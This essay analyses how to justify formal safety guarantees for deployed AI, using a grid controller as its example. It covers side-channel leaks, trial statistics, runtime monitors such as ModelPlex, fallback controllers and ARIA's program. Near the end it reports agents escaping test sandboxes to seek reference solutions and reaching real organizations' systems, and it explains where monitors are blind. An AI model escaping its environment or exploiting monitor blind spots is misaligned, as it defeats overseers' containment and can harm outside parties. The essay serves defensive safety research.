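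A direct experiment avoids much of this. Each day a coin flip decides whether the AI's schedule or the operators' schedule runs, and a separate team uses reserves to bring delivered power and price to the same fixed values in both cases. Any systematic difference in the hospitals between the two schedules is then a leak at those values. The experiment would reveal the effect of the diesel exhaust even if nobody had thought of exhaust, as long as someone counts admissions. But it tests only those values of power and price, so it could miss a problem like the misleading supply report in the earlier example, which did harm only during a shortfall.

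Pearl's instrumental inequality lets an engineer look for a leak without holding the price fixed. It requires that a coin decide who runs each hour and that the boundary variable fall into bands. If the AI (a) affects the hospital (W) only through the price band (B), then for every band b

Σ_w max_a P(B = b, W = w | a) ≤ 1.

Suppose the price is normal and the hospital overflows in 70 percent of the AI's hours, and the price is normal and the hospital copes in 60 percent of the operators' hours. These add up to 130 percent, so in at least 30 percent of all hours the price would be normal whoever was in charge, but the hospital would overflow only under the AI. A change in price can't explain the overflow in those hours. Unlike a test of screening off, the inequality allows for common causes of the price and the overflow, such as the weather.

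The test misses moderate leaks, though. Suppose the price is normal in 80 percent of hours under either, and the AI raises the chance of overflow in those hours from 10 to 30 percent. The sum is 24 + 72 = 96 percent, which is within the limit. If the price were normal in every hour, the sum would be 120 percent and the test would detect the leak. The test is therefore most sensitive when the price hardly varies.

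A negative control tests for an effect where the modeled route can't produce one. Suppose a village near the city has its own generators and fixed prices, so the grid's power and prices don't reach it. If asthma admissions in the village rise on days when a coin flip puts the AI in charge, something other than power and price must be responsible. A village upwind of the diesel plant would miss an effect carried by the plant's smoke, so choosing a control requires some idea of what the side route might be. Another useful control is a dummy controller, which computes schedules that nobody carries out. If hospitals still seem to fare differently on its days, the comparison is biased.

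None of these tests can show that the leak is zero, but an engineer can use a sensitivity analysis to report how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the earlier example, with a gain of 3, the boundary route accounted for at most 0.12 of outside change. If the tolerance is 0.20, the conclusion fails once the leak exceeds 0.08. The designers assumed a leak of 0.05, and at that level the conclusion fails if the gain exceeds 3.75. The analysis doesn't make either assumed number more likely to be right, but it gives critics a specific claim to dispute, such as that no side route can change hospital admissions by more than 8 percent.

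### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose engineers test 3,000 of the AI's actions and find no leaks. If the true rate of leaky actions were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. So they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one action in 1,000 is leaky. With n clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million clean trials, which would take 342 years at one trial an hour.

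The limit applies only to actions drawn in the same way as the tested ones. An AI that takes the best of N randomly drawn actions can be up to N times as likely to take any particular action as a single random draw, so the limit must be multiplied by N. If the engineers tested random schedules and the AI picks the best of 20, the limit rises from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. If it picks the best of 10,000, the limit exceeds 100 percent and no longer rules anything out. Engineers can avoid this increase by testing the schedules that the AI actually picks, but they have to repeat the tests whenever an update, a new season or a change in fuel prices alters its choices.

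The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand consecutive hours cover about 18 weeks. If conditions persist for a week at a time, so that one clean hour nearly guarantees a clean week, there are effectively only 18 trials, and the upper limit is about 15 percent.

An experiment that finds no leak may have missed a small one. Suppose a hospital overflows in 10 percent of hours under the operators and 10.1 percent under the AI. To detect this difference by the usual standards (a 5 percent false alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection), an experiment would need about 1.4 million hours with the AI and as many without it, or about 160 years of each. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as long.

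The gain is even harder to establish by testing. For any two tested values of the boundary, the change outside divided by the change in the boundary is a lower limit on K. More tests can raise this limit, but no finite number gives an upper one. Suppose engineers vary a region's power from 95 to 105 percent of normal in steps of 0.1 percent, and a factory runs perfectly at all 101 settings, so the estimated gain is zero. The factory could still fail completely at 98.35 percent and recover within 0.005 percent on either side, a gain of 20,000. Machines with a resonance can behave somewhat like this, shaking violently at one speed and running smoothly just above and below it.

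If the engineers already knew K, the tests would limit how much the factory's output could vary between measurements. No setting in the tested range is more than 0.05 percent from a tested one, so with a gain of 3 the output could differ from the nearest measurement by at most 0.15 percent. But that argument assumes K, so it can't also justify K. Covering several variables at once also requires many more tests, since ten regions with 101 settings each have about 10²⁰ combinations.

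Testing random settings gives a weaker result but requires no assumption about K. If 3,000 randomly chosen settings produce no failure, then with 95 percent confidence failures occupy less than about 0.1 percent of the range. This supports a version of the continuity premise that holds except at rare settings, which is adequate for a controller that doesn't favor those settings. An optimizer may favor them, for example if running a line at its resonance costs less.

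### Moving a search result down one place

For algorithms that people already use, researchers have measured influence directly. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a quantity for this. Let a₀ be a platform's present behavior, A a set of alternatives, and z(a, q) the outcome for user q under behavior a. Performative power is

max over a in A of the average over q of E|z(a₀, q) − z(a, q)|.

This is an outside change relative to a baseline, averaged over users and maximized over what the platform might do. Because it is a maximum, the effect of any one alternative is a lower bound on it. The paper uses the effect, taken from an earlier study of search advertising, of showing an advertisement in the top slot instead of the next one. The top slot adds 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of 21 percent over the lower slot.

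In 2017, the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favoring its own shopping service in search results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much such arrangements affect clicks. They had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results on each participant's screen. For every search, it chose at random between the normal page and six alternatives, such as swapping two results or hiding the advertisements. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for people to notice. Repeating a search gave the same arrangement, so that participants would not see results jump around.

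Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. The top Google result normally received 43 percent of clicks. When it was moved down one place, it received 24 percent. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. For searches where Google showed a shopping box, advertisements, the box and a drop of one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 percent.

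Swapping two adjacent results is the smallest change a search engine can make to a ranking, and it shifted clicks by 19 points. Moving a result down a second place added only 8 more. An engineer who had tested only the two-place move would have estimated 13.5 points per place and understated the effect of a one-place move by almost a third. Even a limit of one place of movement per result would permit a 19-point shift on every search.

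Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they knew and trusted, so the sample may not represent search users in general, though the Commission had reported a similar effect of a two-place move in Britain. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise caution about the Bing results, which come from only about 600 searches. The design also assumes that the arrangement of results in one search doesn't affect what a person does in the next, so it would miss a slow loss of trust in the search engine or a habit that forms over months.

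They estimate the effect on a shopping site's traffic by multiplying three shares. Suppose Google sends 80 percent of the site's visitors, 70 percent of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and rearrangement can remove about 53 percent of those clicks. Google can then redirect about 30 percent of the site's traffic. They state that the calculation needs independence assumptions. It also counts only visitors who come through Google, so the real effect is larger if shoppers who no longer find the site there also stop recommending it to friends.

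### Conversations with AI assistants

An AI assistant's influence is harder to measure by counting clicks. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people hold spoken conversations with a language model about the merits of feminism, and randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. Two versions held opposing positions. The third was non-directive, but people who talked to it also shifted in favor of feminism.

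A designer who used a neutral assistant as the baseline would count that shift as zero impact. The alternative baseline is a world in which the person has no conversation with an AI. The three conditions differ in what the model does, but all include a conversation, so the experiment is better suited to comparing assistants with each other than to comparing an assistant with none.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use instead, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that risked leading people to distorted beliefs, to value judgments that were not their own, or to actions against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were much more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. The rate rose over time. At a million conversations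 a day, a rate just under one in 1,000 would mean almost 1,000 severe cases daily, and 3,000 trials without a failure can barely exclude a rate that high.

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm in what people and the model wrote. They ran no experiment and didn't follow what people did afterward, so their study can't establish how much the assistant changed anyone's life. It does show that user approval is an unsafe measure of whether the assistant is good for people, because users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. A company that relied on approval would be favoring those conversations.

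## Building and monitoring deployed systems so that the premises hold

Tests can reveal that a leak or a gain is larger than the designers thought, but can rarely show that it is small for the actions an AI will choose. Engineers can also change the system so that a premise holds by construction. A hospital with an hour of battery power is less sensitive to a shortfall whether or not anyone has measured the gain. Each such change affects particular terms of the bound, L + K(ε + 2δ), which came to 0.17 for the grid with L = 0.05, K = 3, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01.

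### Which term each measure shrinks

An AI that can only write numbers into generator and battery settings can't mislead the control room, so removing its free-text reports lowers the leak L. If the reports accounted for 0.03 of the 0.05, the bound falls to 0.14. This is an example of least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires and is denied everything else by default. Krentsel and colleagues would apply the rule both to AI agents and to the software those agents write. It doesn't help with diesel exhaust, because the AI has to be able to change the settings that produce it.

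Physical separation also lowers L, and it blocks routes that access rules miss. For example, programs on separate machines can't signal to each other through a shared cache. The grid company could similarly reserve one maintenance crew for hospital generators. If the AI then wore out power stations, repairing them wouldn't use up the crew time that hospitals need.

A limiter between the AI and the grid can cap how far delivered power deviates from the operators' schedule. Suppose it compares the power the AI orders for each region with the schedule and trims any difference above 2 percent down to 2 percent. Delivered power then stays within 2 percent of the schedule, plus or minus the meter's error, even if the world model is badly wrong about the effects of the AI's orders. The meter's error replaces one of the two δ's in the bound. If that error is 0.002 and a similar cap covers prices,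 the bound is 0.05 + 3 × (0.02 + 0.002 + 0.01), or about 0.146. The other δ remains because it is the error in estimating what would have happened without the AI, which a meter cannot measure.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that some simple hardware guarantees may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not. Their examples include sensors that reliably reveal tampering, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time, or that can be switched off remotely.

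A limit on how fast the AI may change its settings lowers ε for each step and gives people time to react. A limit on how long it runs reduces the number of steps over which deviations add up. In the earlier example with a carry-over factor of 1.1, the bound was 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. If the AI is switched off after 10 steps and nobody repairs the damage, the bound still grows to about 7 over the next 40 steps. A time limit is therefore most useful where old deviations fade by themselves. It also leaves the AI less time to wait for a vulnerable moment. The AI that could trip a line with a tiny shift in 98 percent of cases when it had 1,000 hours to choose from could do so in only about 9 percent when it had 24.

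Damping lowers the gain K. Batteries in hospitals, spare capacity on lines and longer notice before a disconnection all do this by making the outside respond less to a given change in power. Halving K lowers the bound from 0.17 to 0.11. The benefit is larger when the outside affects the grid in turn. With the feedback strength of 0.2 used earlier, halving K lowers the bound from 0.425 to about 0.157. But hospitals and factories belong to other people, who would have to agree to the changes. A one-hour battery also only moves the threshold, since an AI that leaves a hospital short of power for 61 minutes still cuts it off.

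Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period leaves less to verify. With the earlier 0.1 percent chance of model failure at each step, confidence is about 90 percent over 100 steps, compared with 37 percent over 1,000. But confidence over ten periods of 100 steps is still 37 percent if each renewal repeats the old proof with the old model. Renewal reduces δ and the chance of failure only if engineers use it to update the model, for example by adding the solar panels that households have installed since the last proof.

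### Checking the model against the meters

If a world model allows a region's demand to lie between 4 and 6 gigawatts and the meter reads 6.3, the model is wrong, even if the proof is sound. Conformance testing is a systematic search for contradictions like this. Engineers give the model and the real system the same inputs and check whether the model allows the behavior they observe. They can do this with recorded data before deployment and continue while the system runs. The test is of little use for rare events, since a week of readings is too short to check a claim that something happens at most once in a million hours.

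ModelPlex, a method developed by Mitsch and Platzer, checks a running system against its verified model. It applies to systems that combine a digital controller with continuous physics. It derives a formula from the model, with a proof that the formula is correct. The formula relates the measurements before a step to the control choice and the measurements after it, and a program evaluates it as the system runs. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the central theorem, that the system is safe if the formula is true of the current measurements and control choices. Simplex, an older kind of monitor, checks only the controls, while ModelPlex also checks whether the behavior of the physical world matches the model, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains.

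Suppose the grid model implies that, after the AI's latest orders, the frequency can fall by at most 0.1 hertz in the next second. If it falls from 50 hertz to 49.85 in that second, the check fails, although 49.85 is still an acceptable frequency. The engineers learn that the model is wrong before the error has done any harm.

Such a monitor can put an upper bound on δ, rather than just an estimate. While the alarm is silent, the measured values are within the monitor's tolerance of the prediction, so δ for the AI's run is at most that tolerance plus the sensors' error. A smaller tolerance gives a tighter bound but causes more false alarms. A monitor that checks once a second, with a one in a million chance of a false alarm each time, would interrupt the AI unnecessarily about 32 times a year.

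The δ for the baseline needs different evidence. Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing software in stages, including shadow deployment, in which the software receives real inputs but its outputs have no effect. Human operators still run the grid during this stage, so engineers can compare the model's baseline predictions with what happens. Once the AI is live, engineers can check the predictions for the AI's run, but the baseline evidence becomes outdated because they can no longer observe the grid without the AI.

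Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a method he calls introspective environment modeling. An algorithm analyzes the system and derives conditions on its surroundings under which it will work correctly, choosing conditions that a monitor can check as the system runs. This suits places like busy streets, where nobody can list in advance everything that might appear. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car includes monitors that check whether the car is still in the conditions its designers assumed.

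### Handing over to a fallback

An alarm is useful only if something safe can take over. Switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. The backup has a smaller specification and depends on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Ammann describes the main controller, the monitor and the backup as a single system whose combined behavior the verifier certifies. The main controller can then be a neural network too complex to verify, provided the monitor rejects its unsafe choices in time.

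Suppose the frequency is falling by 0.1 hertz a second, the backup needs two seconds to stop the fall, and the limit is 49.5 hertz. The backup must take over at 49.7 hertz or above. A monitor can block a bad control choice before it takes effect, but it can detect an error in the model only from its physical effects. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* shows that the monitor detects such an error as early as possible, and that the backup could still recover in the model if it acted when the violation began. But this result relies on the model whose error set off the alarm, so engineers still need some margin in case the real grid behaves worse than the model in other ways.

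For the grid, the natural backup is the human operators' usual procedure, which is also the baseline. Returning to it stops the AI from adding to the deviation but doesn't undo what has already happened. The operators need regular practice, which they get if they run the grid on days chosen by coin flip. Choosing the days at random also gives engineers the data they need to look for side routes.

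### What a monitor cannot see

A ModelPlex formula contains only variables in the model, and the program can evaluate it only with sensor readings. If the AI runs the diesel plant beside the city, frequency, power and prices behave as predicted and every check passes. A monitor that raises no alarm is therefore good evidence for the fidelity premise and almost none for the mediation premise. Krentsel and colleagues note that monitors generated from the same requirements and model may inherit their omissions, and they want operators to review the monitors and add independent measurements. For the grid, these could include air quality and hospital admissions, though they usually change only after harm has begun.

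Monitoring does not establish the continuity premise either. Records show how hospitals responded only to the shortfalls that have happened, so they give only a lower limit on the gain. Engineers can still have the monitor raise an alarm when power or prices leave the range for which they have evidence. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes something similar for robots. In its example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts the shortcut is safe, but its data contain none of the forklift traffic there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This would help with an optimizer, which tends to pick options the model overrates. The paper sets out a research agenda rather than a tested system, and its method still depends on knowing which variables define a familiar situation.

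### How ARIA's program changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program planned for run-time checks from the start. In the program's 2024 founding thesis, Dalrymple called for software that would compare incoming data with the world model, especially with the claims used in a safety proof, and for a backup policy to take over when verification failed. To be chosen, an application had to be "predictable in principle", meaning "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". The science had to be well understood and the relevant quantities measurable, so that the main difficulty was the number of components.

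Those criteria favor applications in which the fidelity and continuity premises are already plausible. Real-time power dispatch fits them well, while weather prediction, also on the thesis's list, fits only over short periods. None of the criteria addresses effects that bypass the model, though the thesis narrowed that problem by asking for specifications focused on harm that comes from within the system.

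ARIA first decided not to fund specialized models, and explained why in an interview on 28 November 2025. Dalrymple said in the interview that he would probably have chosen no team for the work anyway. The agency then dropped its planned second call for applications to physical systems and moved to cybersecurity, though the first round of projects continued. According to the web page for the program that Ammann now directs, the original plan assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann's new thesis, from May 2026, gave two reasons for the overall change. AI had progressed faster than expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training models to building tools. International agreement on using AI only behind verified safeguards had also become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient. It is spending £22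 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

Dalrymple also said that work on software gives results sooner, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

The change isn't evidence against the bridging premises, because none of these reasons is that models of physical systems proved inadequate. But the program did cancel the stage that would have tested its guarantees on more physical systems, where those premises are harder to meet than in software.

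### Can a world model be good enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Two, already mentioned, are that a model can include its own uncertainty and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. The third is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which can succeed only if the world is predictable enough. If AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

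This reply has some force against deliberate takeovers, but it covers less than the bridging premises need. A planner can choose a route through only the parts of the world it understands, and the people who write a model may not know what the planner knows. Many harms also need no plan, as when the grid AI poisons a city's air with diesel exhaust without predicting anyone's asthma.

A verifier can reject every action whose consequences the model can't predict. This keeps the guarantee but may make the AI useless. For instance, if the model is too coarse to distinguish safe software from software with a hidden security flaw, the verifier must reject both.

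Krentsel and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that anyone can certify a model of an open, changing world as complete. Such a certificate would be a claim about what the model leaves out, so no reasoning inside the model can establish it, and adding detail only raises the same question about the larger model. Testing in the real world does not rely on the model, but many important conditions, such as large outages, are too rare, costly or dangerous to test. The world also changes, partly because of the system itself.

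They allow an exception for bounded problems. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and returns their sum, dropping any multiple of 256. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so engineers can state the requirement exactly and cover every case. Even then, the guarantee covers only the arithmetic. To cover how long the adder takes or what it does when it overheats, engineers have to extend both the requirement and the model.

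Andrew Dickson argues more broadly against relying on formal verification for AI safety. He says that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, that the AI threats people fear most are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions of a complex physical system in enough detail. These objections are serious for a specification like "cause no harm" but matter less for narrower claims. For example, an engineer can show that a bridge will survive a given earthquake without modeling the region's economy.

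Bridges also show how useful an incomplete model can be. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. No engineer certified that the theory was complete. But a bridge doesn't search thousands of options for one that the theory gets wrong, so the record of bridges is only partial evidence about an AI that does.

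Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that a model can be complete, and Krentsel and colleagues agree that evidence can narrow the gap between model and world. They differ mainly over how useful it is to put a number on the remaining doubt. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula takes the chance of model error at each step as given. Years of meter readings can support an estimate of that chance for a quantity in the model. For a route the model omits, the best evidence is how often similar models have omitted something important, and that record is of little use for a new kind of system.

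### Three deployments compared

How well the premises hold depends on what the AI or software can do and where people use it. The table compares the grid controller, a verified software component such as the seL4 kernel, and a language-model agent with broad access to computers and people.

| Premise | Grid controller | Verified component | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Strong for frequency and power, weaker for prices | Strong if the hardware matches its model | Weak, because nobody has a model of everything it can reach |
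| Mediation | Partly achievable by design | Strong for memory, weaker for timing | Only as good as its isolation |
| Continuity | Plausible away from thresholds | Hardly needed if the proof allows no difference at all | Fails for text and commands |
| Sentinel | Plausible for regional harm, weak for one hospital | Weak, because a stolen secret may leave no trace | Weak outside the logs |

For the grid controller, the evidence on fidelity is as strong as any physical system could offer, because the physics is well known and meters can check predictions every second. The mediation premise needs restricted outputs, separate maintenance crews and randomized experiments, because each covers routes of influence that the others miss. The continuity premise has to be justified customer by customer, starting with hospitals and others for whom a small shortfall is dangerous. This case depends on ordinary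 engineering and on experiments that a grid operator could run, but Ammann's thesis reports no completed demonstration on a grid.

The evidence is strongest for the verified component. In HACMS, a program at the American defense research agency DARPA, teams of attackers tried to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 held up under this sustained attack. That is better evidence for mediation than a proof alone, because the attackers could look for routes the proof had left out. But it covers only the attacks they tried, and researchers have measured timing leaks on seL4. It also concerns small components, since the effort of writing proofs has grown quickly with the size of the system. Continuity matters little here, because if a proof shows that one program has exactly zero effect on another through the modeled channels,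 and the model is right, there is no effect for the gain to amplify.

For the open-ended agent, the main evidence comes from failures. In the July 2026 escape mentioned earlier, an OpenAI model got out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the service the environment used to fetch software. According to Krentsel and colleagues, it was seeking the test's reference solutions on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In separate evaluations of Anthropic's Claude, a misconfigured environment gave the models internet access although their instructions said they had none. In three of 141,006 runs, they got into the systems of real organizations and treated them as part of the exercise. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have contained no breach about 94 percent of the time.

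These cases overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the tasks involved hacking and the evaluators had reduced the models' built-in safeguards. Krentsel and colleagues also conclude that standard measures, such as blocking outbound connections and keeping passwords out of reach, would have contained the breaches. So the mediation premise failed in ways that engineers know how to fix, at least for computer networks. Isolation does not control how the agent's output affects the people who read it, and no one has a verified model of those people or a useful measure of small change for them.

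A low-impact constraint on modeled variables therefore offers an open-ended agent's users little protection. Designers can do more by restricting what the agent may produce, for example by accepting only programs that come with a proof that a small, trusted checker can verify. Dalrymple expects such a checker to be much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The agent would then influence the world mainly through these programs, and designers would face the same questions as for any verified component, including whether the requirements are complete. The data store that kept none of its customers' data could have passed the check if the proof had relied on the benchmark's predictable values.
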